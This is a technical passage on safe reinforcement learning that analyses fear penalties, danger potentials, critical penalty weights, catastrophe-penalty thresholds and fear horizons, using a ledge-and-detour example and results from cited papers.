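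Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw in a world of four squares, where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal. They added a reward of 1 for moving away from the goal and averaged the results over 50 runs. The converted reward kept the agent from reaching the optimal policy, and more exploration at the start of training didn't help. An agent that used the current potential in its correction found the optimal policy. The original experiments didn't reveal the problem because they used only helpful advice, which encouraged actions that were already good.

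With the corrected version, an agent given helpful advice learned more slowly than one given no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the potential keeps changing after it has shaped the Q-values, so the correction subtracts more from the recommended actions than shaping had added. They recommend leaving the reward unchanged and using the advice only to influence the choice of actions, with a weight that falls to zero during training.

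### Adjusting a penalty only where it changes the choice

A potential-based term makes the total added reward independent of the agent's choices, but preserving the optimum doesn't require this. For example, adding a second copy of the task reward doubles every return and leaves the best policy the same. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, ADOPS, that allows terms whose total does depend on those choices. It takes any added reward and adjusts it only where it would change which actions are best.

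ADOPS estimates returns from the task reward and from the added reward separately. For each action, it computes x, the amount that would make the action's total return equal to that of the current policy. It then adds a correction to the reward:

min(0, x − ε), if the action has a lower task return than the current policy

max(0, x), otherwise

where ε is a very small positive number. The first case lowers the reward for an action that is worse for the task until its total is also worse. The second raises the reward for an action that is at least as good for the task until its total is at least as good.

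The ledge example uses γ = 0.9, F(L) = 1 and a fear penalty with λ = 1. Before any correction, the totals are 7.55 for the ledge and 8.1 for the detour.

| Current policy | Correction | Total for the ledge | Total for the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | −0.55 − ε on the detour | 7.55 | 7.55 − ε |
| Detour | +0.55 on the ledge | 8.1 | 8.1 |

An agent that already takes the ledge will keep taking it, because the correction makes the detour slightly worse. For an agent that takes the detour, the two routes are tied, so the reward doesn't favor switching. Forbes and colleagues therefore assume that training never settles on an "unstable" policy. The detour is unstable in their sense because the ledge is equally good when the agent takes the detour and better when the agent takes the ledge. An agent that sometimes tries both would come to prefer the ledge.

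The proof for ADOPS also assumes accurate estimates of both kinds of return. With neural networks, an error in the estimated task return can lead ADOPS to correct the wrong action. ADOPS is consistent with the converse theorem of Ng and colleagues because the theorem concerns a fixed term that must preserve optimal policies in every environment, while ADOPS computes its corrections from estimated returns in the current environment.

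Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play almost never scores. The added reward was an exploration bonus for unfamiliar states, which can draw agents into risky play near deadly skulls. Averaged over 20 runs, ADOPS scored higher than earlier methods that preserve the optimum, though some of those had only one or ten runs. Only a variant that phases in the corrections during training beat the plain exploration bonus by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038). The tests covered one game and one kind of bonus, and they don't show how the method would handle a danger penalty.

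One of the earlier methods failed completely in the same test because it let the agent keep every bonus until the end of the episode and then subtracted them all at once. To cancel a bonus from the first move, the final subtraction has to be larger by a factor of 1/γ for each move of delay. With γ = 0.99 and up to 4,500 moves, that factor exceeds 10¹⁹. The agent soon learned to stand still and never scored a point. Cancelling each bonus after one move worked better than any longer delay tested. Applied to a fear penalty, this one-move version gives the slightly larger danger potential described earlier, Φ(s) = −λF(s)/γ.

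## How large a penalty must be to change the optimal policy

A fear penalty can change which policy is optimal once its weight λ is large enough, whereas a correct danger potential never does. The threshold for λ depends on how much task return the agent gives up by avoiding danger and how much that reduces its exposure to danger.

### Why return and exposure can only fall

Take two penalty weights, λ₁ and a larger one, λ₂. Let π₁ be a penalised optimum at λ₁, with task return J₁ and danger exposure D₁, and let π₂, J₂ and D₂ be the same things at λ₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own weight, so

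J₁ − λ₁D₁ ≥ J₂ − λ₁D₂

J₂ − λ₂D₂ ≥ J₁ − λ₂D₁

Adding the two lines cancels the task returns and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(D₁ − D₂) ≥ 0, so D₂ can't be larger than D₁. The first line then gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ λ₁(D₁ − D₂) ≥ 0, so J₂ can't be larger than J₁ either. So as λ rises, the penalised optimum's exposure and task return both fall or stay the same.

Exposure here is calculated from the danger estimate F, so lower exposure does not necessarily mean fewer catastrophes. At γ = 0.99, the detour is optimal without any penalty. Suppose F wrongly assigns a danger of 1 to A, the first stop on the detour, and 0 to the ledge. The agent then switches to the ledge once λ exceeds about 0.4. Its calculated exposure drops from 1 to 0, but its rate of falling rises from zero to one in twenty.

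### Critical weights

For any fixed policy, the penalised return J(π) − λD(π) is a straight line in λ. It starts at the policy's task return and slopes downwards at a rate equal to its exposure. A finite problem has finitely many policies that never randomise, so the best penalised return follows the highest of finitely many lines, and the optimal policy changes only where two of them cross. The crossing point is the critical weight:

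λ = [J(π₁) − J(π₂)] / [D(π₁) − D(π₂)]

The numerator is the task return the agent gives up, and the denominator is the exposure it avoids. In the ledge example, the numerator is 0.45 and the denominator is F(L), because the detour has no exposure. The optimal policy changes to the detour at λ = 0.45 if F(L) = 1 (a fall is possible) and at λ = 9 if F(L) = 0.05 (a fall is improbable).

The same structure appears wherever a decision-maker is penalised for using a scarce resource. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024), which studies remote sensing, proves that the optimal value of the penalised objective is piecewise linear in the penalty and that the constrained quantity is constant along each piece. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves a version with several penalties.

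With more than two routes, there can be several critical weights. Suppose the agent can also cross a second ledge that has a handrail. It falls from this ledge one time in 50, but it gets a reward of −0.42 on the first move, so the route's task return is 0.9 × 0.98 × 10 − 0.42 = 8.40. Let F be 1 on the bare ledge and 0.4 on the ledge with the handrail, in proportion to the chance of a fall.

| λ | Ledge | Handrail | Detour | Penalised optimum |
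|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.55 | 8.40 | 8.10 | Ledge |
| 0.25 | 8.30 | 8.30 | 8.10 | Ledge or handrail |
| 0.5 | 8.05 | 8.20 | 8.10 | Handrail |
| 0.75 | 7.80 | 8.10 | 8.10 | Handrail or detour |
| 1 | 7.55 | 8.00 | 8.10 | Detour |

A small change in λ therefore usually leaves the optimal route unchanged, but occasionally switches it to a quite different one. A designer who tries only λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 would not discover the handrail option.

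Some policies are not optimal at any weight. If the toll were 0.62, the handrail route would return 8.20, still more than the detour returns, and its exposure would be lower than the ledge's. But at λ = 0.45, where the ledge and the detour tie at 8.10 after the penalty, the handrail would get only 8.02. As λ increased, the optimal policy would switch directly from the ledge to the detour. For the handrail to be chosen at some λ, it must return more than 8.28, because an agent could get 8.28 with the same exposure of 0.4 by taking the ledge 40% of the time and the detour otherwise.

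A large problem has too many policies to list, but the crossing points can still guide a search. *A Gradient-Aware Search Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes an algorithm that looks for the weight that fits a given cost limit. The algorithm keeps one weight that is too small and one that is large enough, finds where the lines of their optimal policies cross, solves the problem again at that weight, and repeats. With the toll at 0.42, starting from λ = 0 and λ = 2 gives the lines for the ledge and the detour, which cross at 0.45. Solving the problem there gives the handrail, with a penalised return of 8.22. Its line crosses the other two at 0.25 and 0.75. Solving at those weights finds no better policy, so they are the only critical weights.

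### Correcting a reward and distorting it

Let K be the actual harm from a fall, in the same units as the reward. A fall happens on the second move with probability 0.05, so the risk of falling lowers the ledge's true return by 0.9 × 0.05 × K = 0.045K. Switching to the detour is an improvement only if 0.045K exceeds 0.45, or K > 10.

If the task reward omits a loss larger than that, a fear penalty can correct the omission. If the reward already includes the loss, the penalty counts the same danger twice. With K = 5 already in the reward, the ledge has a return of 8.325, only 0.225 more than the detour. A fear penalty with F(L) = 1 then makes the detour optimal once λ reaches 0.225, and the agent needlessly loses 0.225 of true return by taking it.

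| True cost of a fall | Charge already in the reward | λ, with F(L) = 1 | Route taken | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.3 | Ledge | Ledge |
| 5 | 5 | 0.3 | Detour | Ledge |
| 20 | 0 | 0.3 | Ledge | Detour |
| 20 | 0 | 0.5 | Detour | Detour |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | Detour | Detour |

The same penalty of 0.3 is harmless in the first row, harmful in the second and too weak in the third. A designer can't tell from λ and F alone which case applies. If the reward already fully accounts for the harm of a fall, the correct λ is zero, and the designer can still use the danger estimate as guidance by putting it in a danger potential.

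With three routes, it also matters that F is proportional to the real risk. The scores of 1 and 0.4 are proportional to the fall probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02, so a fear penalty with λ = 0.045K has exactly the same effect as subtracting K from the reward for each fall. At K = 10, the handrail is the best route, with a true return of 8.22 against 8.10 for each of the others, and λ = 0.45 makes it optimal. If F only indicated whether a fall is possible, both ledges would score 1. The bare ledge's penalized return would then exceed the handrail's by 0.15 at every λ, so no λ would make the handrail optimal.

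### Charging for the catastrophe itself

An alternative is to give a large penalty for the catastrophe and none for the dangerous states. This requires no danger estimate, but the penalty may come long after the agent has entered an irrecoverable state, as when a car is travelling too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) assume that once the agent enters such a state, a catastrophe follows within a fixed number of moves, whatever the agent does. For the car, that number is the time it takes to stop completely. They also assume a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome.

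In their set-up, the agent stays in the catastrophe forever and loses C on every step there. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max. Let H be the longest delay before an inevitable catastrophe, counted from the unsafe action. At best, the agent earns r_max for H moves after that action and then loses C on every later one, which adds up to

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can stay safe forever, so at worst it earns r_min on every move, for a total of r_min/(1 − γ). The agent is certain to prefer safety if the best unsafe total is below the worst safe one. Rearranging gives

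C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The penalty C applies at every step from the catastrophe onward, so its discounted total at the moment of the catastrophe is C/(1 − γ). If a programmer instead ends the episode there and subtracts C once, the penalty is a hundredth of the required amount at γ = 0.99. The table gives the total for rewards between 0 and 1.

| H | Total penalty at γ = 0.9 | Total penalty at γ = 0.99 |
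|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 376,000 | 173 |

At γ = 0.99, an agent's total discounted reward is at most 100, so a penalty of 10.6 is about a tenth of that maximum and a penalty of 173 exceeds it. The required penalty grows as 1/γᴴ because the agent discounts the catastrophe by a factor of γ for each move of delay. An agent with γ = 0.9 gives almost no weight to anything 100 moves away, so the penalty must be large enough to offset that discount.

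The proof by Thomas and colleagues leaves out the reward from one move. They define the delay as starting in the irrecoverable state, but the agent also earns a reward on the move into that state. Including that reward raises the total from 10.6 to 11.7 for a delay of ten. The difference matters little unless a designer sets the penalty right at the limit.

For many tasks, the bound is far larger than the penalty needed, because it assumes the agent earns the highest possible rewards on the way to a catastrophe and the lowest possible rewards if it stays safe. If rewards lie between 0.5 and 1 instead, with H = 10 and γ = 0.99, the bound on C is −0.45. No penalty is necessary, because the catastrophe already ends a valuable stream of reward. The same applies to simulated robots that earn a bonus for staying upright. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus from three of their four test tasks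 so that the task reward would not encourage safety on its own.

An agent rarely knows exactly what its actions will do, so Thomas and colleagues extend the result to a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states. If the set always contains the true next state, the agent can plan for the worst state in it. The same C then guarantees a safe choice wherever some action has a worst-case value of at least r_min/(1 − γ). Far from the training data, the sets become large and their worst cases very bad, so there may be no such action.

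Their practical algorithm averages over several models instead of taking the worst case, which they found too conservative, and it recalculates C from the smallest and largest rewards observed so far. With H = 10 and γ = 0.99, it had far fewer safety violations than several other safe-learning methods and reached comparable returns. The experiments support using a penalty of this size, but the proof doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.

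### When a larger penalty does no further harm

If perfect safety is possible, a penalty on the catastrophe can be too small but not too large. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that above some finite threshold, every policy that is optimal under the penalty avoids failure and achieves as much task return as any other policy that avoids failure. An agent that never fails never incurs the penalty, so doubling it doesn't change the return on the routes the agent takes.

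The theorem applies when the environment is deterministic, the agent starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever, and every irrecoverable state leads to failure within some maximum number of moves. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, its formula gives a sufficient one-off penalty of about 12.7 if that maximum is 10 moves and 177 if it is 100. These are close to the corrected figures from Thomas and colleagues because both proofs compare the best unsafe outcome with the worst safe one.

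In a finite problem, the optimal policy under a fear penalty also stops changing above the last critical weight. If some policy has zero exposure, the agent then follows the zero-exposure policy with the highest task return. But F may also mark states that a careful agent can pass through safely, like the mountain road in the earlier example. A large λ keeps the agent out of these states, so the final policy may differ from the one under a penalty for the fall itself, which would not keep the agent out.

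The threshold depends heavily on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simplified satellite that can fire a thruster towards or away from a planet. It fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and its target is a distance of 10, where it can stay in balance. They computed the exact optimum with γ = 0.6 for three reward functions meant to describe the same task.

| Task reward | Penalty needed |
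|---|---|
| 1 at the balance point, 0 everywhere else | Any positive penalty |
| 1 whenever the distance is between 9 and 11, at any speed | 111 |
| A charge for high speed and for using the thruster | 136 |

The penalties in the table give every safe option a higher value than every unsafe one. The first reward needs almost no penalty, because the satellite earns it only by doing something safe. The satellite can reach the balance point from every recoverable state, so its optimal policy is safe even without a penalty.

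The second reward is also positive when the satellite is passing through the right distance too fast to stop. The third is negative in some safe states, so the satellite can avoid further negative reward by crashing. In general, Massiani and colleagues find that rewards can raise the threshold only if they are positive in irrecoverable states or negative in recoverable ones.

At γ = 0.6, the second reward adds up to at most 2.5 over a lifetime, yet the necessary penalty is 111. Each step lasts one second, so discounting reduces a penalty of 111 that is ten seconds away to about 0.7.

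A more patient agent doesn't always need a smaller penalty. In another example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot driving along a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end, which takes five seconds from the edge. If it drives off the edge instead, it earns 1 per second during a one-second fall and then breaks. A reward t seconds away is multiplied by e^(−t/τ), so a larger τ means a more patient robot. Their formula gives a threshold penalty of 16.5 at τ = 0.3 and 4.3 at τ = 2, but for very large τ the threshold rises again towards 6. That limit is the 5 units the robot avoids losing by falling plus the 1 unit it earns on the way down. The threshold is high at small τ because the robot heavily discounts the penalty for breaking, and it rises again at large τ because the robot fully counts the reward it would lose by staying on the shelf.

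The guarantee is about exact optima. In a neural network, changing the values of safe states can change those of unsafe states, and vice versa. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough in that case. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, since a very large one can interfere with exploration and numerical accuracy.

Many current algorithms also reward randomness, which is called entropy regularisation, and this removes the exact threshold. The optimal policy then gives every action some positive probability. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty then recovers the perfectly safe policy. However, a large enough penalty pushes the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen limit, and above a finite threshold the most probable action in each state matches that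 of the best safe policy. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues builds on a method of this kind, so even exact training would leave its agent a small chance of choosing an unsafe action. A designer can remove that chance after training by having the agent always take the most probable action.

### A penalty for every task reward

The thresholds so far assume that an unsafe action leads to a catastrophe for certain. When chance is involved, a penalty has to be larger the less likely the catastrophe is. If the agent falls from the ledge with probability q, the ledge returns 9(1 − q), and a charge of K for each fall makes the detour optimal when

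K > 1/q − 10

This gives the earlier threshold of 10 at q = 0.05 and a threshold of 990 at q = 0.001. The safer ledge needs the larger penalty because the agent almost never incurs it and keeps nearly all of the short route's advantage.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty on unsafe states that makes optimal policies safe, whatever the task rewards are. A policy counts as safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state, so the definition still applies when chance makes some risk unavoidable.

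They bound this penalty with two properties of the environment. The diameter measures how many moves the agent can take to reach an ending, and the controllability measures how much its choices affect the probability that the ending is a safe one. Switching to a less safe policy can gain the agent at most (r_max − r_min) × diameter in task reward. If every such switch raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least the controllability, a sufficient penalty is anything above

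(r_max − r_min) × diameter / controllability

In the ledge example, rewards range from 0 to 10, the longest route takes 3 moves, and the choice of route changes the probability of a fall by 0.05. The bound is therefore 10 × 3 / 0.05 = 600, which is sixty times the penalty needed to change the optimal policy at γ = 0.9.

An early version of this theorem made the stronger claim that with any penalty below the bound, the optimal policy is unsafe for all task rewards. The satellite example contradicts this. Its optimal policy under the first reward is safe with no penalty, while under the other rewards, safety requires a penalty above 100. The ledge example without discounting is a cleaner test, because the theorem concerns tasks that end and the satellite's task has no natural end. On the ledge, the agent takes the detour even with a penalty of zero, far below 600.

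A penalty that is too small for at least one task reward can still work for many others. Nangue Tasse and colleagues gave lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty and proved that computing it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

Their newest algorithm, in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), no longer uses the diameter or the controllability. The agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. This penalty adapts to the scale of the task reward without tuning, and the agents learned safe policies in simulated control tasks.

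The ledge example shows that the rule does not account for q. If the estimates start at 0 and then become accurate, the highest is 10, so the penalty is also 10. At q = 0.05, this penalty makes the two routes tie. At q = 0.001, the penalty would still be 10, but it must exceed 990 for the detour to be optimal. The agent would therefore keep crossing the ledge unless errors in its estimates had widened their range enough.

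### Risks that the agent cannot avoid

Very large penalties are harmless only if a perfectly safe policy exists. Suppose the agent also falls on the last move of the detour in one episode out of 1,000, and a third route takes 20 moves but reduces the risk to one in 10,000. The long route's task return is only 1.35 because the agent discounts the goal heavily. With a penalty of K for each fall, the agent switches from the ledge to the detour at about K = 10.4, and from the detour to the long route at about K = 8,460.

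If a designer assumed that larger penalties do no harm and set K to 10,000, the agent would give up five-sixths of its task return to avoid a fall that happens once in 1,000 episodes. If the detour were perfectly safe, increasing K further would never make the agent leave it.

This example still has a last critical weight, but above it the optimal policy is the one with the lowest discounted risk, however low its task return. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to random disturbances as long as the agent can stay safe under all of them. When that is impossible, they expect a failure penalty to make the optimum worse, and they suggest setting a limit on risk instead.

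*The Weakest Link* (2026) states a similar condition for training language models to reason, with a penalty that applies when a running cost exceeds a threshold. As the penalty grows without bound, the best achievable return falls or stays the same. If it converges to a finite value, the optimal policy enters the penalised region with probability zero. To make a finite value possible, the designer sets the threshold high enough that most correct answers from an earlier model do not exceed it. This shows that acceptable answers exist, but the new model must also be able to produce them every time.

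### Risks that the designer accepts

Many designers would accept a small risk, such as a fall in 1% of episodes. The best policy under that limit takes the ledge in 20% of episodes (0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01) and the detour in the rest, for a task return of 8.19. No fear penalty reliably produces this policy. With F(L) = 1, the agent always takes the ledge when λ is below 0.45 and never takes it when λ is above 0.45. At exactly 0.45, every mixture of the two routes has the same penalised return, so taking the ledge in 20% of episodes is no better than taking it in all or none of them.

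Massiani and colleagues give a smaller example of the same problem. An agent has two actions. One keeps it where it is and gives no reward, while the other gives a reward of 1 and leads to failure. Let θ be the probability that the agent chooses the second action. With γ = 0.1, the discounted return and the discounted risk are both 0.1θ, and the designer limits the risk to 0.01. The best permitted policy therefore has θ = 0.1.

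With a penalty of p for failing, the agent instead maximises

0.1θ(1 − 0.1p)

If p is below 10, the expression grows with θ, and the agent always fails. If p is above 10, it shrinks with θ, and the agent never fails. At p = 10 it is zero for every θ, so the permitted policy is optimal, but so are the policy that always fails and the one that never does. The limit of 0.01 doesn't appear in the expression at all, and changing it to 0.02 would leave the agent's choice exactly as it was. (The calculation counts only the first choice. If the agent can choose again after staying put, the best θ is about 0.09, but the critical penalty is still 10.)

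This doesn't contradict strong duality, the standard result that some penalty weight makes the best permitted policy optimal. Strong duality guarantees only that this policy is among the optima, and a learning algorithm could settle on any of them. Under a strict limit, the best policy often has to randomise. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* also finds this, and in its problem the best policy mixes at most two fixed policies. In an ordinary penalised problem, randomising can be optimal only when the actions tie, and then the agent has no reason to prefer the right proportions.

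When the limit applies to a cost that builds up during an episode, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, adds the cost so far to the state and penalises only episodes that break the limit. This recovers the plateau, because raising the penalty then leads to a policy within the limit. For example, a delivery robot allowed three scrapes would receive no penalty for the first three, and its policy could become more careful as it nears the limit. An ordinary penalty for every scrape does not guarantee a policy within the limit.

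## How penalty weight and fear horizon trade off

The critical weights so far assume a fixed danger estimate F. But F depends on the fear horizon k, and a longer horizon penalizes the agent more times for the same catastrophe. Lengthening k therefore has some of the same effects as raising the penalty weight λ. It also moves the first penalty earlier, which can help a great deal, and marks more states as dangerous, which can cancel the penalty's effect on the agent's choices.

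### The exchange rate

Suppose F(s) is the true probability that an agent in state s will reach a catastrophe within the next k moves if it keeps to its policy. When a catastrophe happens, the states within k moves of it are the last k before it. Averaged over many episodes, subtracting λF(s) from the reward in every state gives the same total penalty as subtracting λ in each of those k states and nothing elsewhere. Without discounting, the average penalty is therefore λk per catastrophe.

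With discounting, earlier charges count for more. A charge that comes j moves before the catastrophe is worth γ⁻ʲ times as much as the same charge on the catastrophe itself. The k charges together are worth

λ(γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻ᵏ) = λ(γ⁻ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ)

When F is exact, a fear penalty is therefore a catastrophe penalty spread over the steps before the catastrophe. The table shows how the fear penalty's weight converts to a catastrophe penalty at γ = 0.99, and which weight is equivalent to a single penalty of 20 per catastrophe.

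| Fear horizon k | Cost per catastrophe | λ equivalent to a single charge of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2λ | 3.9 |
| 20 | 22.3λ | 0.90 |
| 100 | 173λ | 0.12 |

A designer who lengthens the horizon from 5 to 20 steps and leaves λ alone has made each catastrophe 4.3 times as expensive.

The ledge example is consistent with the formula. With k = 1 and γ = 0.9, the exchange rate is 1.11. When F(L) was the true probability of 0.05, the critical weight was 9. Multiplying this weight by the exchange rate gives 10, the critical charge for the fall itself.

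The formula is exact only if the catastrophe comes after more than k moves, because the agent isn't penalized for the state it starts in. With k = 2, the formula gives 2.35λ for a fall from the ledge. But the fall happens on the second move, so the agent is still penalized only once, and the true figure stays at 1.11λ.

A safety critic of the kind that Srinivasan and colleagues train has no sharp horizon, but it has an exchange rate too. A state n moves before a failure gets a score of γ_safeⁿ, so the charges add up to at most

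λγ_safe/(γ − γ_safe)

when γ_safe is below γ. At γ = 0.99, this is 1.5λ for γ_safe = 0.6 and 24λ for γ_safe = 0.95, close to the figure for a sharp horizon of 20 steps. If γ_safe equals γ, every earlier step adds the same amount, and the cost of a catastrophe grows with the length of the episode before it.

The main method in *Recovery RL* (2020) hands control to a separate recovery policy when a critic predicts danger. The paper compares it with two simpler methods. One subtracts λ times the critic's estimate from the reward, and the other subtracts a constant when the agent violates a constraint. If the critic is accurate and uses the same discount factor as the reward, the first method is roughly equivalent to the second with a larger constant. That may be part of why the paper found the constant penalty surprisingly effective, even though it uses no critic.

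This trade-off also makes experiments on horizons harder to interpret. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared an agent that estimated risk over the next two steps with one that estimated it over three. Both avoided actions above a fixed risk limit. The three-step agent failed 68 times before its success rate passed 75%, while the two-step agent failed 77 times. The extra step may have let the agent turn away from danger sooner. But a longer horizon also raises every risk estimate, and according to the paper, a stricter limit with the two-step horizon might have worked just as well.

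### When F describes another policy

The exchange rate holds only if F describes the policy being penalized. This is always true on the ledge, because the environment causes the fall and F(L) is 0.05 for every policy. Usually the danger also depends on the agent's skill, so F varies between policies.

Suppose an early policy walks along a cliff-top corridor and steps off the edge with probability 0.02 on each move. With k = 5, F is about 0.1 throughout the corridor. The agent then learns to walk it without ever stepping off, but the designer has frozen F. The penalty for a ten-step crossing is still about λ, although the true probability of a catastrophe is now zero. If another route reduces task return by slightly less than λ, the agent will take it and lose that return without becoming any safer. If F instead comes from a policy more careful than the current one, the penalty will be too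 small.

Updating F only partly helps, because the agent compares actions using the current F and so judges a state by how its current policy behaves there. A clumsy agent learns that the corridor is dangerous and may start to avoid it, even though walking more carefully would be better. Once it stays away, it collects no evidence that a careful agent can cross safely.

The fear model F of Lipton and colleagues never discards its danger examples, so it always reflects the mistakes of policies that the agent has abandoned. Discarding old examples would keep F current but weaken the protection against forgetting past catastrophes.

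### Covering the irrecoverable states

A penalty on the catastrophe alone must outweigh all the reward an agent can collect on the way to it, even when the catastrophe is many steps away. A fear penalty can instead cancel that reward step by step.

Suppose every task reward lies between 0 and 1, the agent receives nothing after the catastrophe, and the environment is deterministic. Let F be 1 in every irrecoverable state and in the catastrophe, and 0 everywhere else. Once the agent enters an irrecoverable state, each move earns a task reward of at most 1 and incurs a penalty of λ. If λ is above 1, the net reward for each of those moves is negative, and so is their sum. An agent that stays in safe states gets at least 0. The optimal policy under the penalty therefore never enters an irrecoverable state, however long the catastrophe takes.

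A penalty weight below 1 would not always keep the agent out of irrecoverable states. The agent would enter them if they gave a reward of 1 and the safe states gave 0.

The next table gives the penalty weight that guarantees a safe optimum at γ = 0.99 when the penalty covers only some of the irrecoverable states. The agent passes through either 20 or 100 irrecoverable states before the catastrophe.

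| States charged, besides the catastrophe | λ needed, 20 irrecoverable states | λ needed, 100 irrecoverable states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 174 |
| Last 5 | 3.8 | 28.3 |
| Last 10 | 2.0 | 15.1 |
| Last 20 | 1 | 7.5 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, the weight grows exponentially with the delay. After 1,000 irrecoverable states it would be about 2.3 million. The bound that Thomas and colleagues derived for a catastrophe penalty follows the same curve. For rewards between 0 and 1, it equals the exchange rate at λ = 1 with k set to the delay, because a single charge at the end must do the work of a charge of 1 on every step before it. (Their bound is lower than the top row by 1 because it leaves out the reward on one move.)

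Massiani and colleagues similarly conclude that if one bad state leads to another, a one-off penalty should apply to the first. Their example of a robot on a shelf, which loses reward while it drives and gains reward while it falls, shows how much smaller this can make the penalty. The original penalty applies when the robot hits the ground, but their formula also gives the penalty needed at the edge of the shelf, after removing the discount for the duration of the fall. The figures below use τ = 1, which discounts a reward one second away to 37% of its value.

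| Duration of the fall | Penalty needed at the ground | Penalty needed at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 seconds | 39 | 1.9 |
| 5 seconds | 295 | 2.0 |

The penalty at the edge rises slightly because a longer fall earns more reward on the way down. It exceeds 1 even for the shortest fall, partly because the robot escapes the negative rewards on the shelf by falling. Because of those negative rewards, the rule that λ need only exceed 1 does not apply here.

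A designer seldom knows which states are irrecoverable, but may know how long a catastrophe can take to happen once it is inevitable. For a car, this is its stopping time. A car that needs four seconds to stop and makes ten decisions a second needs a horizon of about 40 steps. At twenty decisions a second, it needs about 80, and a horizon left at 40 covers only half the stopping time.

If F counts steps along the shortest path to a catastrophe, a horizon of that length covers every irrecoverable state, but it also covers states from which a careful driver could still stop. This breaks the guarantee if every safe policy keeps passing through such states, because the agent may then lose less by ending the episode in a catastrophe, as in the earlier example of jumping off the hill in Adventure Seeker.

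In random environments, the irrecoverable region has no sharp boundary. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues call an action p-irrecoverable if even the best behaviour afterwards leads to a catastrophe with probability at least p. They assume that the catastrophe then comes within H moves with probability at least q, and look for a penalty that makes every such action worse than every action with a risk below p. For rewards between 0 and 1, no penalty satisfies their condition. Their formula divides by qγᴴ − p, which they treat as positive, but they also note that q can't exceed p, so the divisor is always negative.

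If an action with a risk just above p earns more reward than one with a risk just below it, a penalty on catastrophes can't reliably separate the two. A fear penalty has a related problem when F is a probability. To outweigh a reward of 1 on a step, λ must exceed 2 where F is 0.5, but 20 where F is 0.05.

### A horizon that is too long

A larger λ always pushes the penalised optimum towards less danger, as measured by F, but a larger k has no such consistent effect because it changes what F measures.

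Suppose an agent must walk past a cliff to reach a goal. The short route has 10 cells, each 3 steps from the edge, and the detour has 14 cells, each 6 steps from the edge. Each cell gives a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and both routes end with the same reward. Under Lipton and colleagues' formal definition, F is 1 if the distance to the edge is less than k and 0 otherwise.

| Fear horizon k | Cost of the short route | Cost of the detour | Route taken |
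|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 10 | 14 | Short route |
| 4 to 6 | 10 + 10λ | 14 | Detour, if λ is above 0.4 |
| 7 or more | 10 + 10λ | 14 + 14λ | Short route |

When the fear horizon k is 3 or less, neither route counts as dangerous, so the penalty has no effect. When k is between 4 and 6, F marks only the short route as dangerous, and the agent takes the detour once the penalty weight λ exceeds 0.4. When k is 7 or more, the agent is penalized on every cell of both routes. The detour has more cells, so its total penalty is higher, and the agent returns to the short route. Raising λ doesn't make the agent take the detour again, because it widens the gap between the two penalties.

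If slips really do threaten an agent 3 steps from the edge but not one 6 steps away, a designer who lengthened the horizon from 6 to 7 to be more careful would send the agent back to the dangerous route. (A danger potential built from the same F would leave the short route optimal at every k and λ.)

Replacing the sharp cut-off with a gradual one reduces the problem but does not remove it. Let F = gᵈ, where d is the distance from the edge and g is between 0 and 1. When g is close to 1, the horizon is long and gradual.

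| g | F on the short route | F on the detour | λ at which the detour wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.53 | Never |

At g = 0.9, the short route still scores higher on each cell, but not by enough to make up for the detour's four extra cells.

*Recovery RL* shows the same blurring in learned critics. In its navigation tasks, a larger discount factor in the critic made the estimated danger rise more gradually near obstacles, which gave earlier warning. When the factor was too large, high danger estimates spread through the whole space, and safe states became hard to tell from unsafe ones. *TAIL-Safe* (2026), a method for monitoring robots that learn by imitation, describes the limiting case of no discounting. Its danger value depends on the worst safety margin along the rest of the trajectory, and without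 discounting it no longer separates states near the boundary from clearly safe ones.

Some uses of a danger estimate are less sensitive to the horizon. On one task in *TAIL-Safe*, a measure of how well the scores ranked unsafe states above safe ones changed by less than a point when the discount factor varied between 0.95 and 0.99. A monitor can work well if the ranking is right, because the designer can adjust the alarm threshold. In a reward, the size of the scores also matters, because the agent adds them up along each route.

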